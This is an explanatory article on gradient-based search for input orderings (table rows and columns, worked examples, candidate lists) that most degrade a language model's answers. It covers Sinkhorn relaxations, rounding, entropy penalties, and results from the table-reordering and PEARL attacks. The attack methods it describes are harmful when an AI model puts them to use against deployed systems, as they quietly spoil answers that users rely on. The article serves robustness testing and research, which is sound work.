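# Gradient search for the input orderings that most harm a language model

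## Why the order of an input matters and why the worst order is hard to find

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. People often give such a model items that have no natural order, such as the rows of a table, a handful of worked examples, or a set of products to rank. But a prompt is a sequence, so a person or program has to put the items in some order, and the model's answer can change with that order. An *ordering* here is one arrangement of items whose meaning does not depend on their order. Gradient search for harmful orderings is a family of methods for finding the arrangement that makes the model's answer worst.

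Such a search only reorders the input, without adding or deleting text, so the prompt looks normal. An attacker may want the worst ordering to make a system fail, while a tester may want it to learn how badly the system can fail. It is hard to find because even a small table has more layouts than anyone can try. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a search over table layouts that follows the model's gradients, which measure how its error would respond to small changes in the input.

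### How order gets into the model

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector (list of numbers) that represents it at the model's input. The embedding of "Paris" is the same at the start of a prompt as at the end. The network then updates these vectors layer by layer through *attention*, which makes each token's new vector a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, with larger weights on the ones that match it best. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. As McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, attention alone would therefore lose the order of the tokens, and models recover it through position encoding and the attention mask.

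Position encoding starts from *position IDs*, integers (0, 1, 2 and so on) that mark each token's place in the input. Most current models use *rotary encoding*, which takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each one by angles that depend on its token's position ID. The match between two tokens then depends partly on the distance between them.

The *attention mask* is the rule for which tokens may attend to which. PyTorch, a software library behind many of these models, documents it as a grid in which "true" at row *i* and column *j* lets token *i* attend to token *j*. The default is the *causal mask*, which hides later tokens. For three tokens it looks like this:

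$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A *padding mask* marks the empty slots in an input that the model should ignore. Programs often run several texts at once and add these slots to the shorter ones so that the lengths match. In an example from Hugging Face's *Glossary*, a text of eight tokens gets eleven empty slots to match a text of nineteen, and the mask has a zero for each empty slot.

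A *decoder-only* model, the usual design for chatbots, applies the causal mask throughout. Suppose a prompt lists candidates A, B and C in that order. The model computes the vectors for A's tokens without using B or C, while the vectors for C's tokens depend on both A and B. Moving C to the front changes its vectors, even though its text is the same. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, says that reordering changes the tokens' positions, which earlier tokens each one can draw on, and the rotary angles. Removing the position IDs would not fix this, because the causal mask alone carries enough information to reconstruct the whole input order, according to a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues cited in Egressy and Stühmer's *Set-LLM* (2025). A decoder-only model therefore cannot process the candidates as an unordered set.

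There is also no obvious rule for which positions in the sequence matter most. According to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), the causal mask generally favours distant content, while rotary encoding favours nearby content. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Order Fairness*, citing earlier research, that no single order works best across models or tasks. Someone looking for the worst order therefore cannot just move the important item to the middle.

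### Tasks where order should not matter

A task is order-insensitive if its correct answer stays the same under every permitted rearrangement. Chu and colleagues write the ideal for a model as

$$P(y\mid q_{\pi}) = P(y\mid q_{\pi'})$$

where $q_\pi$ is the prompt with its items in order $\pi$, and $y$ is any answer. A model that meets this condition gives every answer the same probability whichever order it receives.

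Tables are the first running example. A program writes the table out as text, row by row, and puts a question after it, such as which of the listed cities has the most inhabitants. The data rows can change order, and so can whole columns, but the header row stays on top.

In the second case, the items are worked examples that the user shows the model before the new problem. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering the examples with the effect of replacing them. They put each of ten sets of examples into ten random orders and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions, for open models of up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-5-nano. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points from reordering the examples and about 2.3 from replacing them. These figures understate how many individual answers change, because answers that flip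 from wrong to right cancel those that flip the other way.

In the third case, the model ranks a list of candidates. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three open models sets of films or books in 20 different orders. They read each ranking directly from the models' probabilities to avoid variation from random sampling. With 25 candidates and no countermeasures, the average agreement between rankings of the same set (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical) was between 0.58 and 0.70. This means that, on average, roughly 15 to 21 percent of all pairs changed order between two rankings.

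Questions such as "what is in the last row?" fall outside the definition because their correct answer changes with the layout. Dong and colleagues removed these questions from their table benchmarks, where they made up around 1 percent. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) excluded 52 of 70 questions from one image benchmark because the wording referred to the position of an image. Retrieved documents need similar care, because their order carries information if a search engine has already sorted them by relevance.

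### Recent models are still sensitive

Paruchuri and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent audits. They tested 18 multimodal models (models that take images as well as text) as served in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini-Pro 3.1. They shuffled five kinds of material: answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixed sequences of text and images. Each model got each question in six orderings, and a question counted as a flip if the six answers were not all the same. Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged from 24 percent for sets of images to 50 percent for mixed sequences. More capable models flipped less, but even Gemini-Pro 3.1, which flipped least, did so on 13.4 percent of questions.

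Some of these flips are noise, because a commercial model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To measure this, the team sent the same ordering six times. On a set of medical image questions, Gemini-Pro flipped on 3 percent with the order fixed and 10 percent with it shuffled, while the smaller Gemini-Flash flipped on 10 percent and 14 percent. Order seems to explain most of Gemini-Pro's flips but a much smaller share of Gemini-Flash's. The fixed-temperature version of this control covers only the two Gemini models, so the split between noise and order is a guess for the other sixteen.

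Order effects are larger when a model has to add up many items. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short items at a time, 1,100 from one class and 900 from another, and asked which class was the majority. They chose items that two of the models could classify correctly one by one, then arranged the same items in seven patterns, such as placing the whole majority at the start, in the middle or at the end. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst pattern, and for a few models by about 90. Models generally did best with the majority first. Two of the fifteen gave no usable answer in around nine runs out of ten, so their gaps mean little. Most of the patterns also sort the items by class, which a random shuffle of 2,000 items would practically never do, so the results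 are more informative about bad orderings than about typical ones.

Neither team went looking for the worst ordering of a particular input. One drew six at random and the other fixed seven in advance.

### The worst ordering as an optimisation problem

To search for it, one needs a way to write an ordering down as numbers. A *permutation matrix* is a square matrix of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and each column. The row stands for a slot in the new arrangement, and the position of the one picks the item that goes there. For three items *a*, *b* and *c*:

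$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}c\\a\\b\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row has its 1 in the third column, so the third item, *c*, moves into the first slot. Reordering a table $T$ takes two such matrices. Multiplying by $P_r$ on the left rearranges the rows, and multiplying by $P_c$ on the right rearranges the columns, giving $P_r T P_c$. To keep the header in place, Dong and colleagues allow only row matrices whose top-left entry is 1.

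What an attacker wants is a bad answer from the *victim model*, the model whose output the search tries to spoil. Scoring answers directly is awkward, because one has to generate text, the text may vary from run to run, and a score such as "right" or "wrong" does not change smoothly. Dong and colleagues use the model's loss on the correct answer instead. With a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$ made of tokens $A_1, A_2, \dots$, the problem becomes

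$$\max_{P_r,\,P_c}\; -\sum_{t}\log P_{\text{model}}\left(A_t \mid P_r T P_c,\; Q,\; A_1,\dots,A_{t-1}\right)$$

where the maximum runs over all permitted permutation matrices. The sum is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and grows as that probability falls. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.3. With worked examples or candidates there is only one list to rearrange, so a single matrix is enough.

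The loss is an imperfect proxy for errors in the model's output. If an ordering lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises almost fivefold, but the correct answer is still the most likely one and the model may well still give it. A search can therefore raise the loss substantially without changing the model's output.

### How many orderings there are

A list of *n* items has *n*! orderings, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Three worked examples have 6 orderings and six have 720, which is few enough to try them all. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *PEARL* with Llama-3-8B, on 100 questions from each of two tasks and with two to six examples per prompt. The worst ordering cut the quality of the answer by at least half, relative to the average over all orderings, on more than 50 percent of the questions in one task and more than 80 percent in the other.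 Adding examples generally raised the average quality but could make the worst case worse.

This method quickly becomes impractical for tables, because every arrangement of the rows can be combined with every arrangement of the columns. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8! layouts, or about 1.6 billion. Adding one row and one column raises the number to about 130 billion. At a thousand layouts a second, testing every layout for a single question would take 19 days for the smaller table and more than four years for the larger one.

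People usually test a sample of orderings, but a sample is a poor guide to the worst case. If one ordering in ten thousand breaks the answer, twenty random draws have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, used a more careful sample to study models that pick one option from a list in a single pass. For a list of *K* options, they tested *K* orders, chosen so that every option took every position exactly once, and counted a question as correct in the worst case only if the model got it right in all *K*. The worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8 percent of its average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2 percent with 151. Part of that drop must come from the standard itself, since a question needs 151 correct answers in the second case and only four in the first. Even so, 151 orders are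 a tiny fraction of the 151! possible orders, and as Liu and colleagues note, their estimates can only understate the true sensitivity.

The number of possible orders is only part of the difficulty. Assigning *n* workers to *n* jobs also has *n*! possible solutions, but standard algorithms find the best one quickly because the total score is a sum of separate scores, one for each pairing. A language model's loss does not split up this way, since the harm from putting one row first may depend on the order of all the rows after it. Dong and colleagues describe the table problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

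### What the searcher can see

The information available to guide the search depends on access to the model. With *white-box access*, the searcher has the model's weights, as with a downloaded open model, and can compute gradients. One backward pass through the network shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. With *black-box access*, which is what most commercial services offer, the searcher sees only the outputs. Each query tests one ordering, and the searcher can choose where to look next only by comparing results.

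Gradients are more informative, but they describe the effect of small changes, and a permutation matrix cannot change slightly because its entries are all zero or one. Row 3 of a table, for example, cannot move a tenth of the way towards the top. Gradient steps can be used only once the matrix is allowed to hold values between zero and one.

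## Replacing a permutation with continuous numbers

One way to keep real orderings while using continuous numbers is to give each row of a table a score and sort the rows from highest to lowest. With scores of 9, 1, 5 and 2, the first row comes first, followed by the third, the fourth and the second. If the third row's score rises from 5 to 5.1, the order stays the same, and so do the prompt and the loss. The order changes only when that score passes 9, and the first and third rows swap. Sorting therefore has a zero gradient almost everywhere, as Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020) point out in *SoftSort*, so the search has no direction to follow.

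The usual solution is to relax the permutation matrix so that the search can pass through intermediate matrices that are not orderings, provided the model can still compute a loss for them.

### Weighted averages of orderings

The most common choice of in-between matrix is a *doubly stochastic matrix*, a square matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Permutation matrices are the special case in which every entry is zero or one. According to the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the doubly stochastic matrices are exactly the weighted averages of permutation matrices:

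$$D = w_1P_1 + w_2P_2 + \dots + w_kP_k, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1+\dots+w_k = 1$$

For example, mixing 70 percent of the order *a, b, c* with 30 percent of the order *c, a, b* gives

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0&0.3\\0.3&0.7&0\\0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the items' embeddings by this matrix fills the first slot with 0.7 times the vector for *a* plus 0.3 times the vector for *c*. A matrix used this way is a *soft ordering*, while a true permutation, which can be written out as text, is a *hard ordering*. Dong and colleagues chose the doubly stochastic matrices for their attack on tables because these matrices form the smallest convex set that contains every hard ordering. The straight line between any two members of a convex set stays inside the set, so a search can move continuously from one ordering to another without leaving it.

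A soft ordering does not define a unique set of probabilities for hard orderings, because different mixes can produce the same matrix. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with ⅓ everywhere is the average of *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and also of *acb*, *bac* and *cba*. The loss of a soft ordering is also not the average of the losses of the hard orderings in the mix, because the model processes one blended input and does so non-linearly. The soft ordering with the highest loss may therefore be far from any hard ordering.

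### The Sinkhorn operator

If the search adjusted the entries of $D$ directly, almost every step would spoil the row and column sums. So the search adjusts a free matrix $\theta$ instead, whose entries can be any real numbers, and a fixed recipe turns $\theta$ into a doubly stochastic matrix. The recipe is the *Sinkhorn operator*:

1. Divide every entry of $\theta$ by a positive number $\tau$, the *temperature*, and exponentiate the result, which makes all entries positive.
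2. Divide each row by its sum.
3. Divide each column by its sum. This usually upsets the row sums a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In symbols, with $N_r$ for the row step and $N_c$ for the column step,

$$S^0 = \exp(\theta/\tau), \qquad S^{l+1} = N_c\left(N_r(S^{l})\right), \qquad D = \lim_{l\to\infty} S^l$$

Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that the limit is doubly stochastic. The steps use only ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient of the loss passes back through all of them to $\theta$.

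For example, with two items, let $\theta_{11} = 1$, let the other three entries be 0, and set $\tau = 1$. Exponentiating gives 2.718 in the top left corner and 1 elsewhere. The row step changes the top left entry to 0.731, and the column step changes it to 0.594. After a second round it is 0.621, and the limit is 0.622.

In this case the limit also has a formula. Rescaling a row or column never changes the ratio $D_{11}D_{22}/(D_{12}D_{21})$, because every factor appears once above and once below the line. The ratio therefore keeps its starting value, $\exp((\theta_{11}+\theta_{22}-\theta_{12}-\theta_{21})/\tau)$. In a 2 × 2 doubly stochastic matrix $D_{22}$ equals $D_{11}$, and the other two entries equal $1-D_{11}$. Solving for $D_{11}$ gives

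$$D_{11} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\theta_{11}+\theta_{22}-\theta_{12}-\theta_{21}}{2\tau}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Only one combination of the four parameters matters. More generally, adding a constant to a whole row or column of $\theta$ changes nothing, so only $(n-1)^2$ independent combinations of the $n^2$ parameters have any effect.

Lowering the temperature pushes $D_{11}$ towards 1, but it also changes the gradient, which is

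$$\frac{\partial D_{11}}{\partial \theta_{11}} = \frac{D_{11}(1-D_{11})}{2\tau}$$

| Temperature τ | D₁₁ when θ₁₁ = 1 | Gradient when θ₁₁ = 1 | Gradient at a tie (θ₁₁ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 2.5 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the gradient at $\theta_{11}=1$ shrinks about 260-fold, while the gradient at a tie grows 20-fold. At a low temperature, nearly all the slope is in a narrow band where the two orders are almost tied. Outside that band, the function hardly responds to small changes, so the search has the same problem it had with discrete permutations.

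Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*, showed what the temperature does for any number of items. The Sinkhorn operator returns the doubly stochastic matrix that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij}D_{ij} + \tau\,h(D), \qquad h(D) = -\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\log D_{ij}$$

The sum on the left is larger when items are in slots where their scores are high. The *entropy* $h(D)$ is larger when each item is spread over many slots, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the weight of the entropy. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $D$ approaches the hard ordering with the highest total score, unless two orderings tie for the highest. When $\tau$ is positive, every entry of $D$ is above zero, so no finite $\theta$ produces a hard ordering exactly.

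Real programs stop after a fixed number of rounds. Mena and colleagues used 20 in their experiments and found that a single round was only slightly worse in a test on jigsaw puzzles. Low temperatures may need more rounds. In the two-item example at $\tau=0.05$, $D_{11}$ reaches only 0.976 after 20 rounds, well short of its limit. The numbers also get large at this temperature, since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. *Learning Permutations with Sinkhorn Policy Gradient* (Emami and Ranka, 2018) runs the rounds on logarithms to limit numerical errors.

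The temperature can vary across the matrix. According to *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (Eisenberg and Lindenbaum, 2026), some items settle into a position early while the positions of others remain uncertain, and a single temperature sharpens them all together. Cooling quickly can lock in early mistakes, while cooling slowly can leave the uncertain positions blurred. Their method measures the entropy of each row and column and raises the temperature where entropy is high. They tested it on sorting, jigsaws and route planning. An attack that reorders a table's rows could plausibly have the same problem if the loss depends heavily on the position of the row containing the answer and hardly at all on the positions of the others.

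### Adding noise to the scores

For a given $\theta$, the Sinkhorn operator always returns the same soft ordering, and so the same hard ordering after rounding, as *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) notes. *Gumbel–Sinkhorn* sampling, which Mena and colleagues introduced, produces varied orderings by adding a random number to every score first:

$$D = S\left((\theta + g)/\tau\right), \qquad g_{ij} \sim \text{Gumbel}(0,1)$$

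Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score in a list and taking the largest total selects each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This turns a random draw into a maximisation over noisy scores, and because the noise does not depend on $\theta$, gradients can still flow to $\theta$.

For orderings, the property holds only approximately. An exact draw would need separate noise for each of the *n*! orderings, but Gumbel–Sinkhorn adds noise to the $n^2$ entries instead. Mena and colleagues call this shortcut heuristic. In the two-item example, the order *a, b* has a total score of 1 and *b, a* has 0, so an exact draw would pick *a, b* 73 percent of the time. Adding noise to the four entries lowers this to about 66 percent.

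The noise mainly helps the search explore. Eisenberg and Lindenbaum describe it as a random search over competing assignments, useful when several have similar scores, and add that it reduces the influence of arbitrary tie-breaking. Without noise, a gradient search follows a single path from its starting point and may settle on a mediocre ordering. However, noise also makes the gradient vary from step to step, so the search may need more steps or several samples per step.

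Attacks on language models have used both versions. According to Dong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues' *PEARL* attack, which reorders worked examples, uses Gumbel–Sinkhorn with scores from a trained network. Dong and colleagues' own attack, which reorders tables, omits the noise and adjusts two parameter matrices for each table, one for the rows and one for the columns.

### Methods that use fewer numbers

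The $n^2$ parameters of Gumbel–Sinkhorn take a lot of memory when there are many items, a drawback that *Creating Sorted Grid Layouts with Gradient-based Optimization* (2025) raises. *SoftSort* goes back to one score per item and blurs the sorting. If $s_{[r]}$ is the *r*-th largest score, the weight of item *j* in slot *r* is

$$D_{rj} = \frac{\exp\left(-|s_{[r]}-s_j|/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-|s_{[r]}-s_k|/\tau\right)}$$

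Each slot holds mostly the item whose score ranks there, plus some of the items with similar scores. The formula needs no iteration. The largest entry in each row always falls in a different column, so picking those entries gives an ordering with exactly one item per slot.

The rows of this matrix sum to 1, but the columns need not. Prillo and Eisenschlos argue that this does not matter for sorting, and they are probably right, but it could matter a good deal in an attack. If nine of ten table rows have scores very close to 0 and one has a score of 1, then at $\tau=1$ the weights of the row with score 1 add up to only 0.59 over all ten slots. If that row holds the answer, the search has raised the loss partly by giving the evidence less weight, which no real reordering can do.

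SoftSort can represent every hard ordering, but far fewer blends. With the absolute difference as the distance, an item's weight is highest in its own slot and never rises with distance from that slot. SoftSort therefore cannot represent an even mix of *a, b, c* and *c, b, a*, in which *a* is half in the first slot, half in the last and absent from the middle. Moving a row from the bottom of a table to the top also means moving its score past every score in between, and the loss may fall along the way.

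Noise can be used with SoftSort too. *Moment Matters* (2026), a paper on inferring cause and effect from data, adds Gumbel noise to the scores before applying SoftSort. With a single list of scores, this amounts to drawing the items one after another without replacement.

*OT4P* swaps the doubly stochastic matrices for *orthogonal* ones, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Permutation matrices are orthogonal as well, so both kinds of matrix surround the same set of orderings. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *OT4P*, start from $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers, place them above the diagonal of a matrix $A$ that is otherwise zero, and compute the rotation

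$$O = \exp(A - A^{\top})$$

where exp is the matrix exponential. They then find the permutation matrix $P$ nearest to $O$ and move $O$ towards it:

$$\tilde{O} = P\,(P^{\top}O)^{\tau}, \qquad 0 < \tau \le 1$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, $\tilde{O}$ approaches $P$. Half of all permutations include a reflection, so no rotation can reach them. For these, the method flips the sign of one column, does the same calculation, and flips the sign back.

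With two items there is a single free number, an angle. An angle of 30 degrees gives

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}0.87&0.5\\-0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

so before the second step the second slot holds 0.87 times *b* minus half of *a*. At $\tau=0.3$ the angle shrinks to 9 degrees and the −0.5 to −0.16, but it is still negative. Blended embeddings are already unusual input for a language model, and subtracted ones are probably further still from anything in its training data.

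On the problems that Guo and colleagues tried, OT4P did clearly better than Sinkhorn. They shuffled the units in each layer of VGG11, an image-recognition network, and used each method to recover the original order. Sinkhorn got 63 percent of the assignments right and OT4P got nearly all of them. In a simulated task of matching 250 worm neurons to their names, with 5 percent known in advance, Gumbel–Sinkhorn got 62 percent right. OT4P got 100 percent at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5, but only 74 percent at 0.7, with wide variation between runs. The team attributes Sinkhorn's lower scores to poor local optima among the doubly stochastic matrices. Attacks built on Sinkhorn might have the same problem, but the result may not carry over to them. The team suggests that OT4P did well on the shuffled networks because that task is geometric, so rotating one network's weights onto another's makes sense.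 A language model's loss on a table has no obvious structure of that kind.

OT4P also has weaknesses. The matrix jumps whenever the nearest permutation changes, and the computation becomes impractical above about 1,000 items. Many permutations also lie on the edge of the region where each matrix has a single set of parameters, which can misdirect the search. In random samples, 51 percent of permutations of ten items lay on this edge, and multiplying by a fixed rotation cut the share to about 8 percent.

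| | Sinkhorn | SoftSort | OT4P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free numbers for *n* items | *n*² | *n* | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 |
| Free numbers for 8 items | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Negative entries | no | no | yes |
| Sums equal to 1 | rows and columns | rows only | neither, in general |
| Main weakness | gradient vanishes at low temperature | items can fade or count more than once | jumps between permutations |

The savings in the table matter little for attacks on prompts, because a few dozen extra numbers are negligible next to a language model's billions of weights. Sinkhorn's guarantee that every item keeps a total weight of exactly 1 seems to matter more, and both *PEARL* and the attack on tables use the Sinkhorn relaxation. SoftSort and OT4P come from work on sorting and matching, and neither paper attacks a language model.

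### Choosing words instead of orderings

Attacks that replace words had already used a similar relaxation. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called GBDA. It keeps a matrix of scores with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. A *softmax*, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, turns each row into weights that add up to 1. During the search, GBDA adds Gumbel noise to the scores and gives the model the weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. When the search ends, it samples texts from the weights until the model misclassifies one. On a news-classification test, GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 95.1 to 3.5 percent.

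In GBDA, only the rows have to sum to 1, because a text may use the same word many times. One division per row is enough, and the positions do not constrain one another. An ordering has to use every item exactly once, so the columns must also sum to 1, which requires repeated rounds of division. If eight slots each picked a table row independently and at random, only 0.24 percent of the results would be valid orderings, and the rest would repeat some table rows and omit others.

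But the search over orderings has a simpler objective than GBDA's. Changing a word can change the meaning, so GBDA adds one penalty for unnatural text and another for text that drifts from the original. Reordering a table requires neither penalty because every permitted ordering preserves the content.

### Building layout rules into the matrix

The easiest rule to build in is a fixed position. To keep the header on top of a table with *n* data rows, Dong and colleagues give the data rows an *n* × *n* parameter matrix $\theta_r$ and place the result inside a larger one:

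$$D_r = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & S(\theta_r)\end{pmatrix}$$

The header has a weight of 1 in its own slot, and no data row can have any weight there. The same construction would keep a row of totals at the bottom.

More generally, one can forbid an item from a slot by setting that entry to zero after the exponential. Multiplying a row or column leaves a zero unchanged, so the entry stays zero through every Sinkhorn round, provided at least one complete ordering avoids all the forbidden entries. Guo, Zhu and colleagues did something similar in the worm task, zeroing the entries that conflicted with the neurons they already knew. However, zeros can only enforce rules about single items. They can't require one row to come directly after another without also fixing where the pair goes.

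To reorder columns, the attack on tables adds a second matrix, $D_c$, and replaces the table $T$ with $D_rTD_c$. A table with eight data rows and eight columns then needs 64 + 64 = 128 parameters. A single matrix over its 64 data cells would need 4,096 and could scatter a row's cells across the table. But the weights in the two matrices multiply, so if each matrix puts a weight of 0.9 on the right item, the cell carries only 0.81 of its own content and the rest comes from other cells.

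Nested lists, such as documents that each contain several passages, need one matrix for the outer order and one for each inner list. If the inner lists are equally long, multiplying the weight of a document in a slot by the weight of a passage within that document gives a matrix that is still doubly stochastic. Four documents with five passages each take 16 + 4 × 25 = 116 parameters and have about 5 billion orderings. Treating the 20 passages as one list would take 400 parameters and allow about 2.4 billion billion orderings, nearly all of which break up the documents. Dong and colleagues expect their attack to extend to JSON and XML, two text formats for structured data that nest in this way. They tested it only on tables, using the fixed header and the separate row and column matrices.

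If there are more items than slots, the matrix is no longer square, and its rows and columns cannot all sum to 1. *SPD* (2026), which trains a language model to rank candidates, instead rescales the rows and columns to other prescribed totals. An attacker could use the same method to choose which candidates appear, but that would change the prompt's content as well as its order.

A layout also includes a format, such as whether commas or vertical bars separate the cells. For a few formats, a softmax over one score per format is enough, because the choice has no constraint on column sums. Blending the formatted prompts is difficult because they can differ in length, which misaligns their tokens. Averaging the losses avoids this problem, but the average can never exceed the highest loss from a single format. Running the search over orderings once per format is simpler when there are only a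 few.

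## Turning the result back into a real ordering

The search produces a soft ordering, but a text prompt holds one whole item in each slot. The last step therefore replaces the soft ordering with a hard one, which can change the loss a lot. The *rounding gap* is the difference between the loss on the soft ordering and the loss on the hard ordering derived from it. If the gap is large, the search has mostly found a way to raise the model's loss with blended embeddings, which nobody can type into a prompt.

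### Why the highest loss can be at a blend

A function is *convex* if its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds the weighted average of its values at those points. Every soft ordering $D$ is a weighted average of hard orderings $P_1, \dots, P_k$, so a convex loss $L$ would satisfy

$$L(D) \le w_1L(P_1) + \dots + w_kL(P_k) \le \max_i L(P_i)$$

and no blend could beat the worst real ordering. But a language model's loss need not be convex. Blending also damages the content. Half of one table row added to half of another may leave neither readable, and then the loss rises because the evidence is gone, whatever the order.

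A made-up example with two items shows the problem. Let $t = D_{11}$ be the weight of item *a* in the first slot, and suppose the loss is

$$f(t) = 1 + 0.2t + 7.6\,t(1-t)$$

The order *a, b* ($t=1$) has a loss of 1.2 and *b, a* ($t=0$) has a loss of 1.0, while an equal blend of the two ($t=0.5$) has a loss of 3.0. A gradient search for the highest loss stops near $t=0.51$. Rounding $t$ to 1 then gives *a, b*, and the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.2.

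Here the search ends with the more harmful of the two orders, but this is partly luck. Adding the term $t(1-t)(1-2t)$ to the loss leaves its value at both real orderings unchanged, but moves the peak to about $t=0.48$, which rounds to the less harmful order, *b, a*.

*Graph Matching* (2014) proves results about this for graph matching, the problem of pairing up the nodes of two networks so that their links agree. It compares two objectives that rank all the permutations identically but score blends of them differently. The convex objective is easy to minimise over the doubly stochastic matrices, but under mild conditions it almost always leads to the wrong permutation. The other almost always leads to the right one, but no efficient method can minimise it in general. Nobody has a comparable result for a language model's loss, so an attacker has to find out by experiment whether an objective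 leads to the right ordering.

### The entropy penalty

One remedy is to lower the score of blends during the search. The *entropy penalty* takes the entropy $h(D)$, introduced above with the temperature, and subtracts a multiple of it from the loss, so that the search maximises

$$L(D) - \lambda\,h(D)$$

Every hard ordering has an entropy of zero, so the penalty changes the scores of blends only. In the two-item example the entropy of the even blend is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, which gives these scores:

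| Weight λ | *b, a* | Even blend | *a, b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.61 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1.2 |

At a penalty weight of 1, the blend still has the highest penalised loss, but at a weight of 2 a real ordering does. Above a weight of 1.9, the penalised loss in this example is convex, so its maximum has to be at a real ordering.

The drawback of the entropy penalty is that it makes every permutation a local optimum. Raising an entry from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$ adds $-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$ to the entropy. This is $6.9\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $13.8\varepsilon$ when it is one in a million, and the ratio to $\varepsilon$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The loss changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Close enough to any permutation, the penalty therefore outweighs any gain from moving away, even if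 the permutation is harmless.

The weight determines how far these traps reach. At weight 1 in the example, the search ends at a real ordering only if $t$ is already below about 0.02 or above 0.97. At weight 2, it ends at *b, a* from any $t$ below about 0.35, including a start at 0.3, and at *a, b* from any $t$ above that. A heavy penalty can therefore return an ordering that depends more on the starting point than on the model.

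*DS++* (2017), a method for matching problems, relies on the fact that the squared entries of an *n* × *n* permutation matrix add up to *n*, while those of a blend add up to less. An attack could use the shortfall as a gentler penalty. In the two-item example the shortfall is $4t(1-t)$, so a weight of 1.9 cancels the hump exactly and leaves $1+0.2t$, which leads to *a, b* from any starting point. At smaller weights the real orderings are not traps, because this penalty has a finite slope there. With a real loss the cancellation would not be exact, and both *PEARL* and the attack on tables use entropy instead.

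### How much the penalty helps

Dong and colleagues tested five weights in their attack on tables, using the same weight for rows and columns. They used three sets of table questions (WTQ, TATQA and FeTaQA) and two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). After each attack, another language model compared the attacked model's answers with the reference answers and scored their agreement from 0 to 1, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

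| Model and dataset | λ = 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WTQ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, WTQ | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama, TATQA | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, TATQA | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama, FeTaQA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, FeTaQA | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The largest effect is for Qwen on FeTaQA, where the score falls from 0.18 without a penalty to 0.14 at weight 10 and returns to 0.17 at weight 20. Qwen scores 0.30 on the original tables, so three quarters of the damage occurs without any penalty. In the other rows, weight 10 lowers the score by only 0.02 or 0.03 compared with no penalty. The differences are reported without error bars, but in all six rows a moderate weight strengthens the attack and most or all of the gain disappears at 20. Dong and colleagues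 attribute the reversal to the search mostly hardening the matrices at high weights and doing little to optimize the loss. They chose 10 for their main experiments using these same evaluation sets, which probably makes the attack look slightly stronger in the main results.

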